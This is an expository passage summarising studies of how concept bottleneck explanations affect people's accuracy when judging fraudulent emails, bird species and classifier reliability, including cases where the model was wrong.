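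In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Everyone classified ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. One group had no help and another saw only the model's label. A third group also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could switch those concepts on or off and see how the label changed.

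| Help | Emails | Birds | Birds the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | about 69% |
| Label | 81% | 79% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 60% |

Bogani and colleagues report the 60% figure. The other figures in the last column are calculated from their rounded averages and could be off by about 5 percentage points.

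All three kinds of help improved accuracy on the emails. On the birds, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without help. The concepts did not significantly raise overall accuracy above what the label alone achieved in either experiment.

When the model was wrong about a bird, people seem to have done best without any help. The differences weren't statistically significant, since each person saw only two such birds, but they are what one would expect if an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing. The pattern was reversed for emails. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw the concepts but couldn't edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. Perhaps participants could judge for themselves whether an email put them under time pressure, but few knew what a Savannah sparrow should look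 like.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. The others mostly used the feature sensibly. With the birds, the group changed a concept 33% of the time when the model had it wrong and 5% of the time when it was right. Excluding the people who never edited anything raises the group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the label. The comparison is less fair because it drops the least engaged people from only one group, although Bogani and colleagues note that the same exclusion made no difference with the emails. Even the people who did edit were right about only 65% of the birds that the model got wrong, no better than people without help.

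The bird experiment was also an easy case for a bottleneck because it used six concepts instead of 112, and the researchers chose photographs in which each was clearly visible or clearly absent.

*EPIC* (2025) explains a network's decision by showing typical examples of the features it responded to. Participants who saw these explanations reliably accepted the network's correct predictions but, as in other studies, had trouble spotting incorrect ones. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a direct measure of how often explanations mislead people who use systems that look for product defects. An explanation counts as misleading if a person finds it helpful but judges the prediction wrongly. In a study with 32 people, 3.1% of the concept bottleneck model's explanations were misleading, the lowest share among three systems. The measure can't separate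 people whom the explanation misled from people who would have been wrong anyway. Separating them would require a comparison group that saw no explanations, like the one in Bogani and colleagues' experiments.

People also have to recognise what is wrong with a bad explanation to reject it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people a simulated classifier's decisions about whether trespassers near a railway were in danger. Each decision came with five other pictures that supposedly activated the classifier in the same way. The classifier had used distance if the people in all five pictures stood as far from the tracks as the person in the original, and had not if their distances varied.

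Participants rated the classifier on a 100-point scale, giving it 60 on average when the distance stayed the same and 49 when it varied. This makes sense, because distance matters for danger. Ratings hardly differed with the background, at 55 when it stayed the same and 54 when it varied, even though the background didn't matter for danger and a classifier that relies on it may fail in other places. Only 5 of the 59 people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones and 40 had no clear preference. All of them had first watched a video explaining that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the classifier can recognise other pictures. If a classifier relied on the background, a written rule would have to name it, which might make the fault easier to notice, but Müller and Klausing didn't test one.
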